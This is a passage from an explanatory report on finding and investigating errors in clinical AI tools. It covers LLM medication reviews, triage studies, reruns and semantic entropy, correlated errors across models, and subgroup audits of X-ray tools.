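Invented cases leave out much of what makes real patients difficult, so Normand and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b review records from a health service database covering 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They selected 300 patients: 100 who met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing, 100 similar patients who met none, and another 100 who met none, half of whom the model had flagged in an earlier run. They excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. From each patient's coded medical history, the model listed any problems with the medication and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then graded each review.

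The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems that needed action, as well as 12 of the 71 patients without such problems. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully appropriate action for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, it was completely correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. A hospital that checked only whether the model raised an alert would have missed most of its errors.

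The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in uncertain situations | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without consulting the specialist team |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
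| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, although together they made up the intended dose |
| A sensible goal with unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |
| False facts | 25 | Describing Monomil XL as an opioid |

Normand and colleagues class the first four causes, with 153 failures, as faulty reasoning about context. The other 25 failures are factual errors, which gives a ratio of about six to one. The ratio depends on how the misunderstandings of practice are classified, because the researchers attribute them to missing knowledge of British prescribing conventions, which are seldom written down. Counting those 30 failures with the factual errors gives 123 to 55, or just over two to one.

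Some failures of context may not come from training. The records contained no free-text notes, so the model often had no information about the patient's wishes or prognosis. The instructions required specific action, and the model had no way to ask for more information. But the instructions also said that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose, and told the model to consider whether the patient was near the end of life. The model still made errors of both kinds, so better instructions alone may not be enough.

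The model did worse on complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The average score barely changed when a line was added describing the patient as White, Asian or Black, ranging from 0.471 to 0.474. However, the advice for individual patients could still have changed in ways that cancel out in the average.

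Many of the errors also varied from run to run. When the researchers ran each case ten times, patients the model had first flagged were flagged again in 96.4% of runs, but those it had not first flagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9%. A single review could therefore make a false alarm look isolated, or miss the model's tendency to raise false alarms.

The researchers estimate that if staff had followed the faulty advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm. The study relied on one clinician, who saw the model's answers while grading them. Normand and colleagues used the model's inconsistency between runs to estimate that this raised the measured agreement on whether a patient had a problem by at least 7.9 percentage points.

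### Whether newer models have fixed these failures

Many of the models in these experiments have successors, which may not fail in the same ways. There is some evidence of improvement in emergency triage. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. These models recognised 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The corresponding figures for ChatGPT Health were 48% and about 10%.

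Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this difference to unstated priorities. Suppose a missed emergency is r times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, and the patient has a probability p of needing emergency care. The expected harm is p × r without a referral and 1 − p with one, so referral is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and about 17% if a missed emergency is five times as harmful.

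The researchers asked each model separately for a probability and a recommendation, then calculated the value of r that its choices implied. All the models, including GPT-5 mini, ranked the cases well by urgency, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as harmful, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

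The missing instruction is one cause of the under-triage by the counterfactual test, even though training produced the default that the instruction overrode. The defaults varied between models and between settings of the same model, so a supplier that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change the number of missed emergencies. Unstated priorities do not explain all of the under-triage, because at the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5 mini's own probability estimates would have allowed.

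The good results for newer models come from the same 64 emergency cases about asthma and ketoacidosis. These vignettes have been public since February 2026, so later models may have been trained on them. Results from tests with other material are less encouraging. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' accounts that became more complete step by step. At each step, a model could ask for more information, suggest managing the problem at home, or recommend ordinary or urgent care.

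A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the results of 10 of the 11 models. But when the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers given with that instruction asked for it. One would expect this if training had rewarded models for answering when they should hold back, although the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because GPT-5.5 had to assign one label to each answer, even when the answer mixed advice with questions.

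*ELICITED* (2026) tested language models on triage conversations based on hospital records, using a five-level scale in which 1 is the most urgent. It counted under-triage as severe if a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 still made such errors, but their reported confidence was lower in those cases, which could help staff decide which cases to check.

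None of these retests repeats Zuo and colleagues' biased consultations or Bedi and colleagues' altered exam questions. The closest evidence on misleading remarks comes from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who ran all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases on two models released between December 2025 and February 2026. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma responses and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis responses, and its recommendations varied most when the patient passed on a misleading remark. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence that another will do well, even if the two are of similar age.

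## Testing one error by rerunning and changing the case

The clinic whose note-taker invented the apixaban entry can investigate that error without waiting for another. Staff can rerun the same recording, change details of it, try similar consultations and run the recording through other models. They shouldn't stop after the rerun, because an entry that doesn't reappear may still turn up in the next patient's note.

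### Keeping the evidence

The pharmacist deleted the false entry from the woman's record, so someone first has to save the note-taker's original draft. The clinic also needs all of the draft's inputs: the recording, the transcript, the template and anything the product fetched from her record. Staff should read the transcript before they rerun anything. If the speech recognition transcribed another word as "apixaban", the language model copied its input accurately and the clinic has already found the fault.

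Usually only the supplier knows which model version, standing instructions and temperature produced the draft. If the supplier has since replaced that version, a rerun tests the new one. If twenty reruns then produce clean drafts, the clinic can't tell whether the update removed the fault or the error was always rare. The result is still useful because the new version will write future notes.

### Running the same recording again

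Suppose staff run the recording 20 more times, with the same version and settings as the original run, and count the drafts that list apixaban. They exclude the original draft because they chose the recording for the error in that draft, so counting it would overstate how often the error occurs.

The count gives an estimate of how likely the note-taker is to make this error on this recording. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. It excludes any error rate that would produce a count this low or lower, or this high or higher, less than 2.5% of the time. If none of the 20 drafts lists apixaban, the upper limit is 0.168, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^20 = 0.025.

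| Drafts that list apixaban | Exact 95% interval | What the clinic can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 17% | The error is not a constant one on this recording, but it could still appear in one draft out of ten. |
| 3 of 20 | 3 to 38% | The error comes and goes, and a single rerun would probably have missed it. |
| 20 of 20 | 83 to 100% | The error is repeatable, so asking the note-taker again will not expose it. |

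Five reruns are too few for most purposes. If an error has a 20% chance of appearing in each run, staff would miss it about a third of the time with five runs, but only about 1% of the time with 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, they would need 59 runs.

The reruns also have to resemble ordinary use. The supplier should not fix the random seed, because every run would then make the same random choices. The load on the supplier's computers can also affect the output, because they process requests in batches. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, measured this effect with two small language models at a temperature of zero. When their computer handled one request at a time, 20 identical requests produced identical texts in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting. When it handled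 other requests at the same time, four of the twelve combinations produced more than one text. A note-taker tested on a quiet server may therefore look more consistent than it is when the server is busy.

### Deciding what counts as the same error

The count depends on what staff record, so they should note what each draft got wrong, including the drug and the dose, as well as whether the draft was acceptable.

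The main experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how much a pass-or-fail verdict can leave out. They tested agents, which are language models that take actions as well as write, on MedAgentBench, a public benchmark where the agent looks up patients in a simulated record system and orders tests, drugs and referrals. They ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs on two models at two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs.

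At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none. In 28, the orders that were placed differed in clinical content, such as the test requested, the value recorded or the dose. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same verdict, a fail. At a temperature of 0.05, Llama's orders differed less often, in 11 of 21 tasks. The other model, Qwen3-4B, had orders that differed in 10 of 20 tasks at 0.7 and 3 of 20 at 0.05.

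Some differences that looked like technical details would have determined whether the order was created. The agents sometimes sent a request to the record system's general address instead of its specific address for orders. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses on the record software itself, the specific address accepted it and the general one rejected it. In the benchmark, the agent receives a success message in both cases, so it has no reason to try again.

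These rates are weak evidence about the agents a hospital might buy. Both models have fewer than ten billion weights, were compressed to four bits per weight, and passed only 18% to 31% of runs. Many of the failures came from writing requests by hand. A newer version of the benchmark's tools removes that step, and GPT-4.1 reached 91% with it. The researchers also found no task in which an agent passed every run while varying its orders. They showed that weak agents can fail differently each time, but they acknowledge that a leading model might not vary in this way.

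### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing 20 drafts by hand is feasible for one drug but slow for a whole note. A word-for-word comparison by computer doesn't work, because it would count "no regular medication" and "patient takes no medicines" as a disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that instead samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

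Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "She takes apixaban 5 mg" implies "she takes apixaban", but the reverse is not true, so these would go into different groups. If a share P(c) of the answers falls into group c, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

Suppose staff give the note-taker's model the transcript and ask it ten times which medicines the patient takes. Seven answers mean "none", two are apixaban and one is warfarin. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers mean "none", it is 0. If staff instead counted answers by exact wording rather than meaning, ten differently phrased answers would give the maximum of log 10, or about 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing.

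For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues break the text into single claims. A language model then writes questions that each claim could answer, and the original model answers those questions several times. They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. A clinic or supplier could test each line of a consultation note the same way.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model correctly dated the launch of a television service, sometimes with the full date and sometimes with only the year, and the method treated this as disagreement. Treating different answers as equivalent could be more dangerous in medicine. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the same Oxford research group, describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system"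 as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames. According to the post, the method takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating a single answer.

The method targets confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues give the medical example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes correctly named the mutated protein KRAS G12C and sometimes named a different mutation, G12D.

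Researchers use the AUROC, or area under the curve, to measure how well entropy detects wrong answers. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 0.80 and 0, and three right ones have 0, 0 and 0.50, which makes six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The first wrong answer has the higher entropy in all three of its pairs, while the second ties in two and is lower in one. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

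Farquhar and colleagues averaged their results over 30 combinations of models and question sets, on subjects including trivia, biology and mathematics. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

If all ten answers wrongly name apixaban, the entropy is 0, the same as when all ten are right. The more of a model's errors repeat this way, the less useful entropy is for detecting them.

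*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. They sampled ten answers to each question, calculated their entropy and checked how well it identified the wrong ones. "Self-agreement" in the table measures how consistently the ten samples gave the same answer, and the last column shows how much accuracy rose when the model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most consistent.

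| Questions | AUROC | Self-agreement, right answers | Self-agreement, wrong answers | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 10.2 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 4.3 |

On the emergency cases, the models were almost as consistent when wrong as when right, so disagreement was little better than chance at finding the errors. Two other sets of questions fell in between, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.58. The emergency result may be poor because an emergency record often doesn't settle whether the patient will be admitted, so a model can give the most likely answer every time and still be wrong for some patients. The researchers conclude that disagreement can help decide which answers to check first, but that agreement never guarantees that an answer is correct.

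They also tried to prevent errors with more elaborate prompts, such as telling the model to verify its own answer. These prompts did significantly better than a plain prompt in 52 of 176 comparisons and significantly worse in 54. Taking a majority vote over ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. A vote removes an error that appears in a minority of runs, but it makes an error certain if most runs contain it. For the clinic, a vote over five drafts would reduce the probability of an entry from 15% to less than 3%, but would not remove one that appears in every draft.

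Some of the best-known commercial models of 2025 also repeated their errors. Gürses and Ceylan (2026) asked eleven models 100 multiple-choice anatomy questions from a Turkish physiotherapy course, in three separate sessions at least 12 hours apart. For 23 of the questions, at least one model chose the same wrong option all three times. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 92 questions correctly in every session, but it chose the same wrong option every time on six of the other eight, so inconsistent answers would have exposed only two of the eight problems. ChatGPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose the same wrong option all three times.

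A wrong answer key could produce the same pattern. Gürses and Ceylan therefore took the seven questions that at least five models had missed in the first session and gave them to two anatomists who had not written them. Both chose the official answer to all seven, which supports the key for those questions but not for the rest.

Three sessions per question is a small sample. If a model is wrong in all three, the exact 95% confidence interval for its error rate on that question is 29% to 100%, so some of the "consistent and wrong" answers might well have changed in a fourth session. The questions were also multiple choice, which limits how many different wrong answers a model can give. Answers can vary far more when a model invents a drug in free text.

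A clinic can measure a model's consistency without knowing the right answer, but consistent answers are not necessarily correct. The preprint *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* tested models on US licensing-exam questions and real patients with rare diseases, and found no correlation between a model's diagnostic accuracy and its consistency, whether the conditions stayed the same between runs or changed. Answers varied less for the rare-disease patients than for the exam questions, so steadier answers did not mean easier cases.

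### Errors after long reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the "Hot Mess" study, Hägele and colleagues sampled each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They found that variation between runs made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer and on programming tasks where they took more actions.

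Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but variation made up a substantially larger share of the error in the half with longer reasoning. Raising the models' reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, usually reduced that share, but the effect was much smaller. Results for model size were mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to vary more, though that trend was noisy.

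Critics first objected to the definition. The measure describes the makeup of a model's errors but not how many there are. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few remaining errors are random scores as highly incoherent. They thought the word "incoherence" therefore encourages conclusions about a model's goals that the measure can't support.

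A second objection to the comparison within each question is that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answer options, while a longer one can reach almost any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers with any model, because of how the questions are built. The correlation would be real, but it would not be evidence of anything specific to the models.

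Replying to the first objection, one of the researchers conceded that parts of the blog post accompanying the paper were sloppy, and said the team had rewritten it to make clear that the measure is separate from the overall error rate. In that post, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. The researcher maintained that the link between task length and variable errors was extremely robust, and that how errors split between bias and variation matters for predicting how powerful systems will fail. He did not address the objection about long and short arguments.

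A clinic can use the correlation to decide how many reruns to make without knowing why the drafts vary. If its AI note-taker reasons at length before writing, one rerun without the error should reassure staff even less than usual. However, none of the main tests was clinical. They used science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, so the effect on consultation notes could be larger, smaller or absent.

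### Changing one detail at a time

Once staff know how often apixaban appears in drafts of the original recording, they can look for what causes it. They change one detail in a copy of the transcript, run the copy another 20 times and compare the counts. If they change two details at once and the drug disappears, they won't know which change was responsible.

In the invented case, staff can replace "atrial fibrillation" with a condition for which doctors don't prescribe blood thinners. If apixaban then disappears, the diagnosis probably triggers it, perhaps because the model learned to pair the two in training. Staff can also add a sentence in which the woman says she takes no medicines. If this removes the entry, the model fills in a medicine when nobody mentions any, and doctors can protect patients by always asking about medication. A third change is to delete the heading "current medication"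 from the template. If the entry disappears too, the empty heading was prompting the model to write something, and the supplier can change the template without retraining the model. If the entry survives all these changes, staff can next check the material that the product fetched from the patient's record.

Small differences between counts are weak evidence that a change mattered. Suppose apixaban appears in 3 of 20 drafts from the original case and 6 of 20 from a changed version. If the change had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise nearly half the time. A rise from 3 to 12 would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time (both figures come from Fisher's exact test). If staff test ten details that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears to matter at the usual 5% level can be as high as 40%, so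 they should repeat any promising result with fresh runs before acting on it.

It helps to include a change that should make no difference, such as a new patient name or a remark about the weather. If apixaban appears in 12 drafts instead of 3 after the weather remark is added, the note-taker is sensitive to wording in general, and a similar jump after a change of diagnosis would not show that the diagnosis has a special effect.

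Where a detail appears in the input can affect whether a model handles it correctly. Gürses and Ceylan gave the models all 100 anatomy questions in one long prompt. The base version of ChatGPT-5 scored 84.0% on the first 25 questions and 29.3% on the last 25, while most models showed only a small difference. The two groups contained different questions, so the test would have to be rerun in a different order to confirm that position caused the drop. Moving the discussion of medication from the end of a long consultation to the beginning would show whether an AI note-taker has a similar weakness.

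### Trying similar cases

Reruns and altered copies are all based on one woman's consultation. To find out whether other patients are at risk, staff need consultations that share the suspected trigger but differ in everything else, including the patient's age, the reason for the visit and the doctor's way of speaking. They also need a comparison group without the trigger. They might write 50 short consultations about atrial fibrillation and 50 about other heart conditions, with no mention of medication in any of them.

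Given a fixed number of runs, new cases are worth more than repeats. With m cases and r runs of each, the variance of the estimated average error rate is:

[variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)/r] / m

Here p_i is the probability of an error on case i, as in the earlier split of the total variance. For the model that fails half the time on a fifth of cases and never on the rest, the variance is 0.04 between cases and 0.05 within them. If staff run 100 different cases once each, the standard deviation of their estimate is 3 percentage points. If they run five cases 20 times each, it is about 9 points, because the estimate depends mostly on which five cases they chose. Rerunning one recording is the right way to study that recording, but it gives a poor estimate of the risk to other patients.

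Suppose the note-taker invents a blood thinner in 9 of the 50 consultations about atrial fibrillation and in none of the 50 others. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 300 such comparisons, so the error is very probably systematic. If it invents one in 4 consultations from each group, the diagnosis is probably not the trigger, but an error in 8% of cases is too common to dismiss. If none of the 100 notes contains an invented blood thinner, the woman's case starts to look isolated, at least as far as this suspected trigger is concerned. However, the upper limit on the error rate for consultations about atrial fibrillation is still about 7%, and staff may have suspected the wrong trigger.

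Test cases that staff write themselves can make an error look more or less common than it is. A script written with apixaban in mind may contain hints that real consultations lack, or it may be so tidy that the error never occurs. Only a check of real notes can show how often the error reaches patients.

### Trying other models

Running the recording through a different product can help locate the fault. If only the clinic's own note-taker invents apixaban, the cause is probably in that product, in its model or in its template and instructions. If a second product invents it too, the error may be shared, and other hospitals should hear about it. Staff should first ask both suppliers which language model they use, since two brands may run on the same one. They also need permission to send a patient's recording to another company. They can avoid needing permission by re-enacting the consultation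 with invented details, or by running open-weight models on the hospital's own computers. Eryılmaz and colleagues ran every model locally because the terms for using the emergency records required it.

Two models can make the same mistake by chance, so a shared mistake does not by itself show a common cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict on public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

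Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A clinic therefore can't assume that models from different companies will make different errors.

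The correlation also makes it less reliable to have one language model check another's work. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others' answers, using the grader's own answers as the key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared errors as correct. A second model that would also have written "apixaban" may therefore approve the note.

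Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that random guessing is the wrong baseline. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option and two implausible ones, and that any model that errs picks them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two unconnected models that both err will then agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, well above the one-third expected from random guessing.

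To allow for such differences, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that model j handles item i correctly as:

P = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

In this formula, θ_j is the model's ability, d_i reflects how easy the item is, a_i is how strongly ability matters for that item, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the method can detect a tempting wrong option. The researchers then checked whether models still agreed more than these probabilities predict. On both leaderboards, most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

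That doesn't prove that the models err independently. The method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so a weakness the models share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the excess agreement almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies that did well on some of the same questions. For the leaderboard with 71 models, they can't say which explanation is right. On the larger leaderboard, the models clustered more by developer and family than by subject specialty, and the researchers conclude that some real dependence exists there.

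The dispute matters more for finding the cause than for protecting patients, because a second model that repeats the apixaban entry can't catch the error, whatever the reason the models agree. But the clinic should hesitate to blame a common flaw in training, since apixaban is an obvious guess for a patient with atrial fibrillation. To check, several doctors could write up the same recording without seeing the drafts. If some of them also list a blood thinner, perhaps because the cardiologist told the woman to "carry on as before", the recording itself is misleading. If none do, but models from unrelated developers keep adding apixaban, a shared cause in the models becomes the more likely explanation.

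## Looking for patterns across many patients

A clinic that tests one case has to guess what triggered the error. Staff can find a trigger that nobody suspected by looking through the records of many patients. Those records also contain patterns that arose by chance, and staff will find more of these as they compare more groups.

### Testing subgroups

Suppose radiologists have confirmed a collapsed lung in 1,000 patients at a hospital, and the AI tool that reads X-rays missed it in 40 of them (4%). Staff sort the patients into 50 groups by characteristics such as age, sex, X-ray machine, ward and other illnesses. Two groups have much higher miss rates than the 4% overall. The tool missed 12 of the 60 patients X-rayed with a portable machine (20%) and 3 of the 20 with a pacemaker (15%).

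If the 40 misses had fallen on the 1,000 patients at random, the probability that exactly k of them would fall in a group of n patients is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × C(1000 − n, 40 − k) / C(1000, 40)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n. Fisher's exact test adds these probabilities for the observed count and every more extreme count. In the portable group, chance alone would produce 2.4 misses on average, and the probability of 12 or more is 0.0000011, about one in 900,000. In the pacemaker group, chance alone would produce 0.8 misses on average, and the probability of 3 or more is 0.042.

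A p-value of 0.042 would pass the usual 5% limit if staff had examined only that group. But they examined 50 groups, and about two would be expected to look this unusual even if none had a raised risk. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of groups. The portable machine's p-value becomes 0.00005, which is still strong evidence. The pacemaker's becomes 2.1, which counts as 1, so that pattern is no longer statistically significant. The count of 50 has to include every group staff looked at, even those they left out of their report.

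The pacemaker pattern is unproven but may still be real. The tool missed 3 of 20 pacemaker patients, which gives an exact 95% interval of 3% to 38% for the miss rate. It missed 3.8% of the other patients, so the data fit both no extra risk and a tenfold risk. The difference would have survived the correction only if the tool had missed at least five pacemaker patients. If the true miss rate were 15%, a sample of 20 would contain five or more misses only 17% of the time, so this test would usually fail to detect a fourfold risk.

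Staff can test this pattern by searching the archive for more pacemaker patients with a collapsed lung and running the tool on their films. They no longer need the correction because they are now testing one hypothesis instead of 50. With 50 new patients, five misses would be enough to reject a miss rate of 4% (p = 0.049). If the true rate were 15%, 89% of such samples would contain at least five misses.

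They should also check whether the two groups overlap. Patients with pacemakers may be frailer and more often imaged in bed, in which case the portable machine could account for both patterns. The pattern in portable images is well established, but the test does not show what causes it.

### The medical algorithmic audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure that both developers and hospitals can use for this kind of investigation. They call a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions a "failure mode", which is close to a systematic error as defined earlier. They also count a correct output as an error if the tool clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the same flaw carries a high risk of future errors. This would include a collapsed lung that a tool detects only because of the chest drain.

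In the first step, scoping, the auditors write down what the tool is for, whom it should benefit and which outcomes are so severe that they should never happen. In the second, mapping, they trace the path from the patient through the scanner and the tool to the clinician, and list what could go wrong along the way. They score each risk for severity and frequency. In an example audit of a hip-fracture detector, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. The combined score only ranks the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a measure of safety.

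The auditors then collect documents, test data, earlier evaluations and details of the model version. They don't need the training data, since they can rarely tell from it which errors will occur in use, although a description of it may reveal groups with too few patients. They rarely get the model's code, but they can learn most of what they would from it by running new cases through the tool.

Testing starts with a close reading of every known error, alongside cases the tool got right. In the hip-fracture audit, bones deformed by conditions such as Paget's disease appeared to be common among the errors. To calculate an error rate for abnormal bones, the auditors then had to find and label all the hips that had them, including those the tool had read correctly. The tool was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall.

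The auditors also test groups based on traits that are usually recorded, such as age and sex, and groups that clinical knowledge suggests, such as patients with drains. Liu and colleagues regard all of these results as leads to confirm in a large enough sample. The auditors may also alter inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers on chest X-rays.

In the last step, reflection, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add a human check, stop using the tool for the affected group or withdraw it. For the hip-fracture detector, the auditors considered excluding patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the fault. Liu and colleagues point out that such exclusions can leave one group with worse care. They also suggest agreeing in advance on "hard stop" thresholds, which are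 minimum levels of performance below which staff immediately stop using the tool.

The paper supports its proposed audit with reasoning and a worked example, but does not compare it with other ways of finding faults. The radiologist Sonam Vadera has since applied the audit in a fellowship project on a commercial chest X-ray tool in Birmingham.

Randomised trials could give auditors ready-made lists of errors, if they reported them. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a protocol published by Kale and colleagues in 2024, describes a planned review of how often trials of AI devices report errors and harms, and whether they analyse them by subgroup. The team began collecting data in April 2024, but no results appear to have been published as of October 2026.

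In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 trial reports, mostly on language models. They found that 27 (36.5%) fully described an analysis of performance errors or explained why there was none. A report had to satisfy every question the reviewers asked on the topic, so some of the other reports may have described errors in part. Only 17 fully reported the model version, and without it a hospital can't tell whether a published error concerns the product it uses.

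### Searching for subgroups automatically

Staff can test only the groups they think of or that the records list. Computer scientists have developed methods that search for groups with many errors, called error slices. Most of these methods follow similar steps.

A neural network first turns each film into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar films have similar vectors. The tool must not have been trained on these films. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that a model usually fits its training data so well that it makes few errors there to study.

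A clustering program then groups films whose vectors lie close together. Some programs cluster only the errors. Others cluster all the films and also take the correct label and the model's prediction into account. In one widely used method, Domino, the fit of a film to a cluster is proportional to:

P(vector) × [P(label) × P(prediction)]^γ

Each probability is the one expected for a member of that cluster. When γ is 0, the clusters depend only on how similar the films are. A higher γ favours clusters of films that the model gets wrong in the same way, even if they look less alike.

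Next, someone has to describe what the films in a cluster have in common. A program can compare their records with those of other films, or look for words that appear unusually often in their written reports. If "pacemaker" stands out, staff can test that description.

Finally, staff count the tool's errors among new patients who fit the description. The original data can't confirm the pattern, because the search picked the group for its high error rate. Even if staff split the 1,000 patients into 50 groups of 20 at random, there would be a nearly 90% chance that the worst group had at least three misses, a rate of 15% or more.

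In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on a model that detects an enlarged heart. They used a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records, and kept 22,281 for testing. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups the search produced, and from 80% to 94% across groups taken from the records, such as age bands and ethnic groups.

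Part of the wider range comes from the disease being more common in some groups. The share of films showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the groups, and the model was much better at recognising normal hearts. Sensitivity, which does not depend on how common the disease is, also varied, from 10% to 98%. But the search formed the groups partly from the model's own predictions. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every film as positive, giving a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Any search that puts high-scoring films together will produce a group like this, even if the model has no special weakness there. The AUC differed significantly in only one of the 15 groups.

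Pacemakers were a defining feature of another group in which the model did poorly, with an accuracy of 76%, although only 200 of the test films had pacemaker annotations. This gives the hospital in the example a little more reason to follow up its own pacemaker patients, even though the disease and the model are different. Other groups had no clear description. Two consisted of films with tubes or other support devices, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the gap. A computer could still assign new films to such a group and warn staff, but the staff would not know what to fix.

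The choice of vectors also affects which faults a search can find. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work for the company AZmed, argue that networks learn to ignore differences in sharpness and noise, so clusters based on a network's vectors may hide faults that come from the scanner. They instead grouped films by how much of each film's signal is coarse structure and how much is fine detail. The AUC of their models varied more between these clusters, in some tests almost twice as much, than between random clusters with the same sizes and the same share of diseased patients.

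Comparing the clusters with random ones is useful because small groups always differ somewhat by chance. But this comparison pooled films from four public collections, so the clusters may partly reflect which hospital the films came from. When Halimi and colleagues searched the external collections separately, they again found clusters with poor results. Results were often worse for films with very unusual profiles too, although in a Spanish collection they were better for two of the three findings.

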